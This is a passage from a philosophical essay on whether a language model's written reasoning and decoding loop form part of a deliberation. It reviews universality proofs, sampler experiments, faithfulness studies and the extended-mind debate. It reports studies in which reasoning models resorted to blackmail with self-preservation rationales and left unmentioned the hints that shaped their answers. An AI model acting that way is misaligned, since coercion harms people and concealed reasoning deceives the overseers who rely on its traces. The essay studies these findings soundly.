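In the theorems about written steps, the mathematician chooses the weights. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) asked instead whether an existing model could serve as a universal computer, one that can run any program given to it as data.

Schuurmans and colleagues used a Lag system, a simple model of computation that Hao Wang introduced in 1963. A Lag system has a string of symbols and a list of rules. At each step it reads the first few symbols, finds the matching rule, adds that rule's output to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. They built one with 262 symbols and 2,027 rules, each matching only two symbols, that can simulate a known universal Turing machine. They then wrote a single prompt with which Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, gave the correct output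 for every rule when the sampler always picked the most probable token.

They checked a table of 2,027 entries. They did not need to run a long computation, because every step of any computation on this system applies one of those entries. The argument is sound if the model behaves the same way each time, so they set the temperature to zero and fixed the random seeds.

The arrangement also needed more than ordinary text generation. A chatbot's program adds each new token directly after the text the network has just read. Here the program gives the network the prompt and two symbols from the front of the string, adds the answer to the end of the string, and moves its window along by one symbol. For some rules the model must produce two symbols and then a stop marker, which the program discards. Without these double outputs the string could never grow, and the system could compute no more than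 a computer whose memory can't exceed the size of its input. Schuurmans and colleagues regard this as a natural extension of normal decoding, though chatbots don't normally run this way.

In this set-up the network only looks up a pair of symbols at each pass. The string holds the data and the intermediate results, and the program's movement along it determines what the network reads next. That favours attributing the computation to the loop. It is weak evidence that any model deliberates, though, as a later result shows. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) reduced the table to 1,857 rules and found a prompt that made a Llama 4 model follow all of them. They then got networks with random weights to pass the same test by training only an encoder and a decoder, which translated the symbols into inputs for the random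 network and its outputs back into symbols. This worked for several kinds of network above a certain size.

Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes a model's computing power accessible through ordinary language, but does not create it. They also argue that trained models fail at reasoning tasks because of how they are prompted, not because of any inherent limit. This emphasis is backwards for the question of deliberation, which depends on what a model does when someone asks it a question in the usual way. Models with random weights have the same capacity, so it cannot distinguish a model that deliberates from one that doesn't. (Whether universality makes deliberation too easy to achieve is a separate objection.) Universality therefore supports the "can" in premise 3 but adds no support for the "sometimes does".

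### Counting layers and bits

For an ordinary reasoning model, simple arithmetic gives a better feel for what the text adds. Suppose that a network has 60 layers. The hundred-token trace for 4, 9, 10 and 13 then allows a chain of up to 6,000 layer steps, each depending on the one before, whereas a single pass allows 60. A reasoning model might well write 2,000 tokens on a harder puzzle of this kind:

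$$60 \times 2{,}000 = 120{,}000$$

The connection between one pass and the next is very narrow, however. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, choosing one of them conveys at most

$$\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6 \text{ bits,}$$

so the whole trace of 2,000 tokens holds at most about 33,000 bits, or four kilobytes. By comparison, one vector of 8,000 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 128,000 bits. In raw size, a single vector at a single layer has room for the entire trace almost four times over.

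Both figures are upper bounds. Many of the 120,000 steps may not contribute to the answer, and most tokens convey far less than 16.6 bits because the context makes them easy to predict. The token "23" after "10 + 13 =", for example, conveys hardly any information in the technical sense, but it is useful because the addition is now done and the first layer of the next pass can start from 23. If the sampler always picks the most probable token, the prompt and the weights determine the whole trace, which then contains the results of completed computation but no new information.

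This also explains why extra passes are not enough. Li and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a model wrote a row of dots in place of its reasoning and did no better than when it answered directly. The dots gave the network more passes, but they could not record what it had worked out, because every dot was the same.

The connection from the last layers back to the first carries only one token at a time. A plan with five parts doesn't fit in one token, so if the last layers have worked one out, the network has to write it out over many tokens before the first layers can build on it. It also has to write out two rival plans one after the other.

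### What the cache carries

The cache, however, gives later passes access to much more than 17 bits per token. At each layer, the network turns every token's vector into a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, then mixes their values, giving the most weight to the best matches. Earlier keys and values stay the same when new tokens arrive, because each position reads only itself and the positions before it. The program therefore caches them, so the network takes in only the newest token as input and reads everything else from the cache.

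In this way, a later pass can use results that never appeared in words, such as the planned rhyme in the carrot couplet. But the cache doesn't return results to lower layers, because a key or value stored at layer 30 is available only to layer 30 of later passes.

It also adds no independent memory. Write $h_i^{\ell}$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ for what layer $\ell$ does. Then

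$$h_i^{\ell} = F_\ell\left(h_1^{\ell-1}, \dots, h_i^{\ell-1}\right),$$

and the starting vector $h_i^0$ depends only on the token $x_i$ and its position. Working upwards from the first layer, every vector at position $i$ turns out to be a function of the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_i$ and the weights. A company can delete the cache when a reply ends and rebuild it from the text when the user writes again, possibly on another machine. Merrill and Sabharwal rely on the same fact in proving one of their upper limits. Their simulation clears its working memory after every token and keeps only the text.

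The text and the weights together determine the probabilities for the next token, apart from rounding differences. If a run stops halfway through the puzzle, the same network can resume from the text so far alone. This supports the claim that the context carries an unfinished deliberation from one pass to the next.

Still, the text may not contain the whole deliberation. While processing "Start with 10", the network may compute that 13 would have been nearly as good, and later passes may use this result although the text never mentions it. Another network might not compute this when given the same text, so recovering the whole deliberation requires the particular weights as well as the text.

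A harder objection a critic can raise is that, in a run with a cache, no pass rereads the earlier tokens, and changing the stored text without updating the cache would not affect the continuation. Internal vectors therefore seem to carry information between passes, while the text is merely sufficient to reconstruct them. In *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, Boman (2026) distinguishes the history of tokens, the network's "work state" (which includes the cache) and the characters that appear on a user's screen. Boman observes that later passes depend on the tokens and never read the displayed characters.

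It seems better for a defender of premise 4 to treat the tokens and the cache as two forms of one context, with the cache being the tokens after processing. A run can continue from the tokens without the cache, or from the cache and the newest token without the older ones. Both cases need the new token, because only it brings a result back to the first layer. A defender could instead reply that the cache doesn't count because it can be rebuilt. But if the sampler always picks the most probable token, the trace can also be rebuilt from the prompt, so it wouldn't count either.

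### Committing to one branch

The sampler produces that token. Suppose that after "Start with" the network assigns probabilities of 40% to 10, 35% to 13, 15% to 9 and 10% to 4, and the sampler picks 10. The text now reads "Start with 10", which doesn't show that 13 was almost as likely. All later passes continue from 10, and 13 is tried as an opening only if the network predicts it again.

In the example, this commitment leads to a dead end, 10 + 13. But it is useful, because the network can't work out a sum until both numbers are settled. Unlike a failed attempt, an option the sampler passes over leaves nothing in the text, so the only options in the text that can meet the second requirement for deliberation are those the model has written down.

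A greedy sampler, which always takes the most probable token, would begin with 10 every time, so ten runs would give ten identical traces. A sampler that draws in proportion to the probabilities would begin with 13 in about a third of runs. This sampler contains no knowledge of arithmetic, but it makes the network continue from openings that the greedy sampler never reaches.

### The same network with different samplers

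Changing only the sampler while keeping the weights fixed shows how much this matters. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, with three open reasoning models of about 32 billion weights each, on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science questions and programming. Besides greedy and random samplers, they tried "soft thinking", which feeds in a blend of the likely tokens during the reasoning instead of choosing one. It averages the tokens' embeddings, the vectors that represent them at the bottom of the network, weighted by their probabilities. In the example, the next input would be a blend of the embeddings of 10, 13, 9 and 4.

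Some researchers had hoped that such blends would let a model follow several lines of reasoning at once. The average scores, in per cent, do not bear this out:

| Model | Greedy | Random draw | Blend | Blend with added randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.6 | 78.5 | 72.1 | 79.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.6 | 82.4 | 80.1 | 83.0 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 76.9 | 83.0 | 79.2 | 83.4 |

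For the first and third models, sampling tokens at random instead of greedily raised the average by six or seven points, with no change to the weights. The largest gain was in programming, where the first model went from 43% to 57% on LiveCodeBench. QwQ-32B did about equally well either way, so not every network needs randomness. Some of these differences may be noise, because a greedy sampler gives only one result per question and a single problem counts for more than three points on the smallest tests.

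Wu and colleagues then investigated why the blends did so poorly. Over nearly a million steps of QwQ-32B's reasoning, they compared what the network predicted after a blend with what it predicted after the most probable token alone. The two predictions were usually almost identical, and often had almost no overlap with the prediction after the second most probable token. In another test, they blended two tokens that led in different directions, with weights of 60 and 40 percent, and examined the network layer by layer. Both continuations gained strength during the first two or three layers, but then the continuation from the more heavily weighted token became dominant and the other faded.

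So the sampler is only partly responsible for the commitment to one branch. When it passes on a blend of tokens instead of picking one, the network still mostly follows one branch within a single pass. This agrees with the evidence that a pass has little capacity for competing plans. Wu and colleagues attribute the tendency to the transformer's design and to training on next-token prediction. But the three networks were trained on single tokens and may have handled blends badly because they were unfamiliar. A network trained on blends from the start might continue both branches.

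For the last column of the table, the researchers randomly perturbed the probabilities before blending, so that a different token could dominate. All three models scored higher than with ordinary random sampling, though only by 0.4 to 1 point. The loop therefore does not seem to need a definite token. These networks apparently need one branch to dominate at each step, and two of the three do better when this is not always the most probable branch.

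### A working part or a wire

None of the theorems about written steps requires a random sampler. Li and colleagues define their transformer's output as its most probable token. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer outputs a symbol directly, so the choice is made inside the network. The universality results also use greedy decoding. So, as far as computing power goes, the loop could deliberate without randomness.

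A greedy sampler does more than carry the network's output back to its input. It receives 100,000 probabilities and passes on only the identity of the largest, so a lead of 51 to 49 has the same effect as a lead of 99 to 1. This operation is very simple, but the loop needs it or some substitute. The loop doesn't need a separate component for it, because an engineer could build the operation into the network as a final layer without changing any token in any trace. If premise 4 requires the greedy sampler to be a distinct part of the deliberation, its truth will depend on how engineers divide up the software.

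The case for deliberation is stronger with more elaborate procedures. Beam search extends several partial texts at once, compares their total probabilities and drops the least probable. It therefore keeps and compares options outside the network, although a more probable text doesn't necessarily contain a better plan.

A sampler that draws at random also contributes the choice of token, which the network's output leaves open. Early in deliberation, this randomness helps by adding variety to the options that the model builds, but it can do harm at the moment of decision. If a model has compared two plans and gives the better one a probability of 51% and the other 49%, the draw affects the outcome more than the comparison does, and it is doubtful that the fourth requirement is met.

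Boman proposes experiments that hold the network's scores fixed while changing how the sampler selects from them, but reports no results. Running such a test at particular points in a trace could separate the effect of sampling the opening moves from the effect of sampling the final choice between finished plans. Researchers could randomise only the opening moves in one set of runs and only the final choice in another, then see which change altered the answers.

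## Whether the written reasoning does the work

A model might write three plans into its context, compare them at length, and then give the same answer it would have given without writing anything. The context would then contain every option but play no part in the decision. Premise 4 says that the text is a constitutive part of the deliberation, which requires the text to at least affect the outcome. Researchers test this by altering the written reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

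### A test for constitutive parts

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a way to tell the working parts of a mechanism from its surroundings. His test is known as mutual manipulability. A component is constitutively relevant to an activity if three conditions hold:

1. The component is part of the system that performs the activity.
2. Some intervention on the component would change the activity.
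3. Some intervention on the activity would change what the component does.

The hippocampus, a region of the brain, passes this test as part of how a rat remembers a route. Damaging it makes the rat lose its way in a familiar maze, and putting the rat in a maze changes the activity there. A log file fails the test because editing it doesn't change the computation it records. David Kaplan argued in *How to Demarcate the Boundaries of Cognition* (2012) that the same test could be used to decide whether things outside the brain are parts of thinking.

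For a language model, the test requires that editing the trace can change the answer and that changing the problem can change the trace. Models clearly write different reasoning for different problems, so most of the research examines whether editing the trace changes the answer.

The main criticism of the test is that nobody can change an activity without changing some of its parts in the same act, because the activity consists of what its parts do. Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter (2016) call such interventions "fat-handed". A similar problem arises when a user adds "I think the answer is B" to a question, and both the trace and the answer shift towards B. The trace may have led the model to B, or the hint may have influenced the trace and the answer separately.

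Craver and two co-authors later restated the idea so that something counts as a component if it lies on the causal path from an activity's input to its output. That is easier to test, but someone who thinks the text is only a tool can agree that it lies on this path (this objection comes up again in the debate about notebooks). Craver's first condition also assumes that the component is inside the system, which is the point in dispute here. So experiments on traces could refute premise 4, but they can't prove it.

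How the answer changes also matters. A specific edit to the written reasoning that leads to a matching change in the answer would be better evidence that the text helps produce the answer than an edit that only disrupts it, since cutting the power to the data centre would disrupt it too.

### Three roles for a trace

Text that comes before an answer can play at least three roles. In *working text*, later steps use what the text says, as when a model writes "13 − 9 = 4" and then continues with 4. *Padding* gives the network more token positions to compute at, but its wording doesn't matter. An *afterthought* is text that the model writes once the answer is already settled. Each role predicts a different pattern of results:

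| Role of the text | Change what it says | Replace it with dots | Remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working text | Answer changes to match | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
| Padding | No effect | No effect | Accuracy falls |
| Afterthought | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Boman proposes a similar set of comparisons, in which the same model answers directly, with its own trace, with a correct trace from elsewhere, with a slightly corrupted trace, and with an irrelevant trace of the same length. Other researchers have run most of these comparisons separately.

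The table oversimplifies, because an answer that stays the same is weaker evidence than one that changes. The model may have corrected the altered step, or it may have reached the same answer by a second route. Pan and colleagues describe a model that tried to solve problems directly from the question while also following the written steps, and the two routes converged in later layers.

### Cutting and corrupting short traces

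In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the first broad set of these tests, using a chatbot with 175 billion weights and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The chatbot's traces were short, averaging about four sentences.

When the researchers cut traces off early and asked for an answer, the results depended on the task. The written reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems.

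The researchers also inserted mistakes into the written reasoning and let the model continue from there. One problem said that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. The model originally multiplied the two and got 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and then chose 4.67%. If the model uses its written reasoning, changing a number there should change the later calculation to match, as it did here. Averaged over the places where a mistake could occur, inserted mistakes changed roughly half the answers on AQuA but only about 7% on the easiest science questions.

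A paraphrased trace led to about the same accuracy as the original, so the benefit did not depend on the exact wording. How much the text influenced the answer was only loosely related to how much it improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by one percentage point, yet the answers depended on the text more than they did on any other task except AQuA. This is compatible with deliberation, since weighing options can settle a decision without improving it. But these traces are too short to contain much weighing, and the chatbot had no special training in written reasoning.

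### Replacing one sentence at a time

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied much longer traces from a reasoning model with 14 billion weights. They chose ten difficult mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged about 144 sentences.

For each sentence $S_i$, they returned to the point just before it and let the model write the rest of the trace 100 times. They kept the runs in which the replacement sentence, $T_i$, had a clearly different meaning, and compared the resulting answers, $A'$, with the answers, $A$, from runs that kept the original sentence:

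$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\right]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions of answers are the same and grows as they move apart.

This design partly avoids the problem of altering two things at once. All the runs share the same text, and therefore the same cache, up to the sentence in question, and they differ only because the sampler draws different tokens from there. If the answers differ systematically, the difference must come from those tokens and their later effects, rather than from anything the network computed before the sentence began.

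Sentences in which the model set out a plan, expressed doubt or backtracked had the most influence on the answer, as one would expect if the text were part of a deliberation. Ordinary calculations, the most common type of sentence, had less influence, probably because the model will usually carry out the same calculation anyway once it has a plan.

One trace comes close to meeting all four requirements. The problem was how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. The model first got 20 by counting four binary digits for each base-16 digit. This is wrong because the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero doesn't count. At the 13th sentence the model began converting the number to decimal, which eventually led it to the answer 19. It noted the conflict with 20, rechecked its arithmetic, and explained why 20 was wrong. The share of runs ending in the right answer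 fell until the 13th sentence, where it rose sharply.

Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the network's attention to individual sentences while leaving the text unchanged. Blocking the sentence in which the model decided to recheck its first answer markedly affected the later sentences where it noted the conflict and explained the mistake. So the comparison of 20 and 19 seems to have drawn on the earlier text. The experiment does not show what would have happened if the comparison had favoured 20, so it does not settle whether the fourth requirement is met. The evidence also comes from only 20 traces, on problems chosen because the outcome was uncertain.

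When the researchers forced the model to answer immediately after the 13th sentence, that sentence seemed unimportant, because the model had not yet done the calculations it led to. Simpler tests that cut traces short, as Lanham and colleagues did, may therefore underestimate the influence of plans.

### Artificial edits and steps that come back

The follow-up, *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), compared sentences written by the researchers with sentences the model could plausibly have written at that point. The researchers used a scenario in which several reasoning models often resort to blackmail, and inserted doubts, ethical considerations and alternative plans into the traces. The sentences they wrote themselves barely changed how often the models blackmailed anyone. Sentences with similar meanings resampled from the model had much larger effects and, for some targets,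 eliminated blackmail.

Experiments that plant text in a model's written reasoning probably understate how much models rely on reasoning they wrote themselves, because a model may treat the planted text as a mistake and override it.

Macar and colleagues also measured how many times they had to remove an idea before it stayed out of the rest of the trace. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" stayed out after one to four attempts, and removing them barely affected the decision. These apparent reasons seem to be mostly rationalisation. Plans were harder to remove, and removing them permanently affected the decision more.

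A defender of the network could rightly point out that if a plan returns after someone deletes it, the text can't have been its only source, since the network can produce the plan again from the prompt and the remaining text. But the decision does change when the plan is permanently kept out of the text, so although the network supplies the plan, writing it down seems to help it affect the decision.

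### Reasons that models use but do not write

Models' written reasoning often leaves out something that influenced their answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave reasoning models questions with hints and checked whether the reasoning mentioned a hint that had affected the answer. Models often mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time, though much more often in some settings, according to the summary in *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026). *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models do mention such hints more often than ordinary models.

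This looks like evidence that the model picks its answer from the hint and then writes the trace to justify it. Macar and colleagues tested that explanation on 40 exam questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". For each question, they took a trace that reached the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the same question without the hint, followed by the first sentence of that trace, then the first two sentences, and so on, and sampled 100 continuations each time.

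Because the hint was no longer in the prompt, it could affect the answer only through the reasoning trace. The hinted answer still became more likely as the researchers included more of the trace, usually gradually rather than at a single sentence. They call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint influences many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in traces produced with a hint. In these cases the trace leaves out a reason for the answer but still carries much of that reason's influence.

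Concealed influences can affect decisions as well as exam answers. In another experiment, a model decided whether to interview a job applicant, and only the name on the CV changed. The name affected which considerations the model wrote down, and some of those considerations changed the decision. For example, sentences calling the applicant overqualified made rejection more likely. The effect of the name on the text is an example of the other half of mutual manipulability, where changing the problem changes the text.

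*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports a separate experiment, which planted hints in the trace itself to test whether they made models omit something they would normally include. The experiment used 50 queries, three reasoning models and 45,000 generated responses. It found that the traces shaped the outputs and that the models didn't disclose this.

Faithfulness and causal influence are therefore different properties. *State over Tokens* (2025) likewise holds that reasoning tokens are an important part of the process that leads to an answer but not a faithful explanation of it. Premise 4 needs only the first claim. An omission matters more for the definition of deliberation, because if a hint the reasoning leaves out determines which option wins, the written comparison may not settle the outcome.

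### Dots in place of reasoning

Padding is a more serious challenge. If a trace helps only by giving the model more computation, removing it would lower accuracy even though its content played no role. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) points out that when answers improve after written reasoning, the benefit could come from the text, the extra computation or the network's hidden states. It argues that before crediting the text, researchers should show that an equal amount of computation without that content does not have the same effect.

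In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced the written reasoning with rows of dots. Accuracy didn't improve on any of the eight tasks, and it fell slightly on some. But *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that transformers could learn to use dots. Brauer and colleagues explain that this took special training on problems whose steps can run in parallel. When the training sequences included reasoning that adapted to each problem, performance with dots stayed at the baseline on the longer problems.

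Recent large models benefit from filler without any such training. According to Brauer and colleagues, inserting 300 counting tokens after the question raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-step factual questions from 18% to 34%. In their own tests of two open models, meaningless filler between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on short systems of equations from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. DeepSeek improved by only three points on problems that required adding two recalled facts. Dots, ordered numbers and ordered letters worked about equally well, but scrambled sequences helped less.

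To find out what the filler contributed, Brauer and colleagues ran DeepSeek on pairs of questions that differed in one fact, such as whose age at death the model had to add to 93. They then replaced the cached vectors at the filler positions in one question's run with those from the other's. The filler tokens were identical, so the swap changed only the network's internal results. The other question's answer typically rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible answers, and became the model's actual answer 13% of the time. The filler positions therefore carry information that the answer depends on and that does not appear in the text.

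Fixed filler tokens give a model more room for parallel work but no more steps in sequence. The network can process a question and a hundred dots in a single pass, and because the dots are chosen in advance, they carry no results back to the first layer. Pan and colleagues conclude from earlier experiments of this kind that each extra token gives a model additional depth of computation, which can't be right for fixed filler. Consistent with this, Brauer and colleagues found that filler computation looked like the model's usual single-pass computation spread over more positions. When DeepSeek wrote out its steps instead, each intermediate result appeared inside the network just before the model wrote it.

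Padding therefore supports the view that the network does the reasoning, not the loop. It remains a form of single-pass computation even when the model writes the padding itself. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, generated its own filler in 71% of attempts when asked to, and a row of counting tokens raised its accuracy on the equations from 29% to 46%. The sampler ran at every token but passed on nothing that the model had worked out. However, the equations involve a chain of only about four steps, and the theorems give no reason to expect dots to replace a long chain of dependent steps.

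### Training on traces that make no sense

The strongest evidence against the importance of the written reasoning's content comes from training. In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Kambhampati and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to write a trace of a search and then solve a path-finding problem. The correct traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm, so the researchers could check every step. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, replacing all the correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones did not make the model worse at the task. Millière and Buckner note that training on such traces gave better results in some cases. Models trained only on correct traces also sometimes wrote an invalid trace followed by a correct solution.

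Subbarao Kambhampati, who leads the group, compares the intermediate text to mumbling to jog one's memory. On his account, the words make it easier for the model to retrieve something that looks like a solution, and their meaning may be incidental. His group's position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), objects to treating such text as thinking. On this theory, the text still affects the answer but doesn't contain options that the model compares. If this is right, a trace could pass Craver's test without being part of any deliberation.

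The experiment with irrelevant traces shows that a network can learn to reach good answers without meaningful steps. It doesn't show that a network trained on meaningful steps doesn't use them, just as people who can add in their heads may still rely on written sums when they write them out. The correct solutions that followed invalid traces are stronger evidence against reliance on the steps, because that model's training favored using them. But an invalid step might still have influenced the solution. Testing this would require altering a trained model's steps and checking whether its solution changed.

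These models also learned one formal task by imitating examples, whereas commercial reasoning models learn from rewards for correct answers on many kinds of problem. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta that he doubts reinforcement learning encourages faithful traces. But rewarding correct answers could favour text that helps the network reach them, even if that text is not faithful. Every researcher Quanta spoke to accepted that negative results from smaller open models may not apply to the newest systems.

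Millière and Buckner base a contrast on the results with invalid traces: each line of a person's scratchpad feeds into the next, while the lines of a model's trace need not. Taken literally, this is wrong, since every token in the trace is input to later passes. They must mean the difference between text that is available to the model and text that affects what it does next, and the evidence that traces do the latter is mixed. *Thought Anchors* identifies some sentences in traces that clearly affected what followed. But Quanta reports a study by Weiyan Shi and colleagues in which 30% to 60% of the steps in open reasoning models' traces had minimal causal impact on the answers.

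### Easy and hard questions

Much of this disagreement has to do with difficulty. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step of its written reasoning, removed everything after that step and made the model continue. They counted how often the error led to a wrong answer:

| Model | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MMLU (exam questions) | BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) |
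|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma almost always ignored or corrected an error in an easy sum. The type of error explains little of this pattern, because the same kind of change to a number led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time in school mathematics but 64.5% in harder multi-step arithmetic. Difficulty depends on the model. On all three sets of questions, Llama was less accurate than Gemma and followed errors more often. Lanham and colleagues had likewise found that larger models generally relied less on their written reasoning.

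The exact figures are uncertain. Two people checked a random sample of Gemma's continuations and found that errors had carried through in 24% of the difficult reasoning cases, compared with 44% according to Jia and Mu's labels. They found 15% for exam questions and none for school mathematics, so the order of the three task types stayed the same.

A wrong answer after an altered step also isn't always a sign of working text. Among the exam subjects, Gemma followed planted errors most often on "global facts", at 53.7%. Those questions test knowledge more than serial reasoning, and some of the planted errors confidently asserted a wrong answer. A model that can't recall a fact may simply copy the answer in the text. The multi-step arithmetic is better evidence because its later steps need the earlier results. A model that corrects a planted error has also used the text, even though its answer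 stays the same. The table therefore doesn't directly measure the share of working text.

DeepSeek's low figures are weak evidence that reasoning models rely less on what they write. Jia and Mu altered the explanation that this model writes after its thinking section, not the thinking section itself, and the answer may already be fixed by then.

Afterthoughts are probably most common on easy questions. In Lanham and colleagues' science tests, the model usually gave the same answer without any reasoning. Afterthoughts also occur late in longer traces, and Bogdan and colleagues excluded every sentence after the point where more than 98% of resamples gave the same answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that a sudden jump in the probability of the answer did not reliably mark an important step. Cutting the trace just before the jump did not harm the answer as expected,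 perhaps because the earlier text was enough for the model to reach it.

Padding's share is harder to estimate, because filler helped a great deal with short equations but very little with adding two recalled facts. It could well be largest on questions of medium difficulty, which a network can nearly answer in one pass. On problems that need long chains of dependent steps, padding should contribute less and working text more, because of the circuit bound. This last point is a prediction from theory, and nobody appears to have measured all three shares on the same set of questions.

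If the prediction is right, the text matters most on problems for which, according to premise 2, a single pass is not enough. The claim about the loop would then apply to hard problems, while on many easy ones the network would determine the answer and the loop would only write out a justification. However, Jia and Mu tested models with at most nine billion weights, and outsiders cannot run the same tests on the leading commercial models because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their raw traces.

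Most of these experiments also alter facts, sums or plans, and few alter a comparison. A more direct test of deliberation would take a trace with two fully developed plans and change only the sentence that says which is better. If the model then chose the other plan, the written comparison would have determined the choice, which would meet the fourth requirement. If the model kept its original choice without giving a new reason, the comparison was probably an afterthought, however carefully written.

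## The comparison with notebooks and other external aids

Premise 4, that the text is part of the deliberation, would remain open even if experiments proved that models use what they write. People use many things when they think, and it isn't obvious which of them are part of the thinking. Philosophers have argued about this mostly using the examples of notebooks, fingers and scrap paper.

### Otto and the parity principle

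The modern debate began with *The extended mind* (1998), a paper by Andy Clark and David Chalmers. One of its examples is the video game Tetris, in which the player fits falling shapes into gaps. The player can rotate a shape mentally, which takes about a second for a quarter turn, or press a button to rotate it on the screen, which takes about 0.3 seconds including the time to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape fits, so the rotation on the screen replaces some mental rotation. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. They expect us to count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking, and they see no relevant difference between the implant and the button except that the implant is inside the skull.

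"The Extended Mind" uses cases like this to support what philosophers now call the parity principle. According to this principle, if a part of the world does something that we would readily count as part of a cognitive process if it happened in the head, it is part of the cognitive process.

In their best-known example, Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum, reads "53rd Street" and walks there too. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because his notebook plays the same role as Inga's memory.

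Deliberation is a process, not a standing belief, so the Tetris case is a closer precedent for a language model than the more famous case of Otto's notebook. Some objections apply only to the Otto case. Gertler (2007), in *Overextending the mind?*, accepts a version of the parity principle but concludes that the mind contains only current attitudes and experiences. On this view, neither Otto's notebook entry nor Inga's unrecalled memory is part of the mind. Someone could accept this and still hold that a deliberation under way on paper takes place partly on the paper.

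We can apply the parity principle to a language model by imagining a network that keeps its growing text in an internal store and runs through its layers again after each new token, with no outside program. It works on 4, 9, 10 and 13 exactly as in the invented trace, then displays the answer. If this network deliberates, it would be odd to leave the store that holds its failed opening out of the deliberation. The ordinary loop does the same with the store outside the network, so by parity its text is also part of the deliberation.

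The argument depends on that "if", so it has no force for someone who denies that the imagined network deliberates. Wheeler (2013) makes a related point about people in *Is Cognition Embedded or Extended?*. He is inclined to think that the extended view is defensible, but not on parity alone, because we first need to know which contributions count as cognitive. He asks for what Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa call a "mark of the cognitive", which must specify what it takes to belong to a cognitive system without assuming in advance where such systems are. The four requirements for deliberation can partly meet this need, since none of them mentions location, but they apply to a whole process and don't determine which contributors are parts of it.

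### The conditions applied to the context

Clark and Chalmers do not count every useful object as part of someone's mind. They list four features of Otto's case. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get the information in it, he automatically endorses what he reads, and he wrote the information down because he had consciously endorsed it earlier. They regard the last feature as a debatable condition, because a person might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception.

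The context easily meets the condition about constant use, because the network cannot make a pass without some context, whereas Otto showers without his notebook and can't read it in the dark. The network may read an earlier sentence without using it, since attention can give it almost no weight, but Otto can also look at a page without taking it in. The notebook serves Otto for years, while a trace may be gone when the conversation ends. That would disqualify the trace as a store of standing beliefs, but options need to be stored only until the deliberation is over.

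Access is also good, since attention can reach any earlier position directly, while Otto has to find the right page. One might still worry that little information returns from the top of the network to the bottom, at most about 17 bits with each token. Clark and Chalmers discuss a similar worry using the case of Lucy, whose biological memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain. In their view, she still believes that the museum is on 53rd Street as long as she can retrieve the information, even inefficiently. They would hesitate only if she had to struggle for it and often failed.

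The condition about trust looks like the weak point, because Otto doesn't check his notebook against anything, while models don't automatically endorse what they have written. In the binary-digits problem that Bogdan and colleagues studied, the model wrote that the answer was 20 and later rejected it. In Jia and Mu's tests, Gemma ignored or corrected nearly all the errors planted in easy sums.

But automatic endorsement is a condition for belief, and it would be the wrong one for deliberation, because a deliberator has to keep options available without accepting them. If a model endorsed everything in its context, it could never reject 10 + 13. It does need to rely on the record of its own work, for example that it tried 23 + 9 − 4 and the result was too big. A model that kept repeating failed attempts because it ignored such records would fail the condition in a way that matters. Occasional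 rechecking doesn't seem to be a failure of this kind, since people recheck their memories too.

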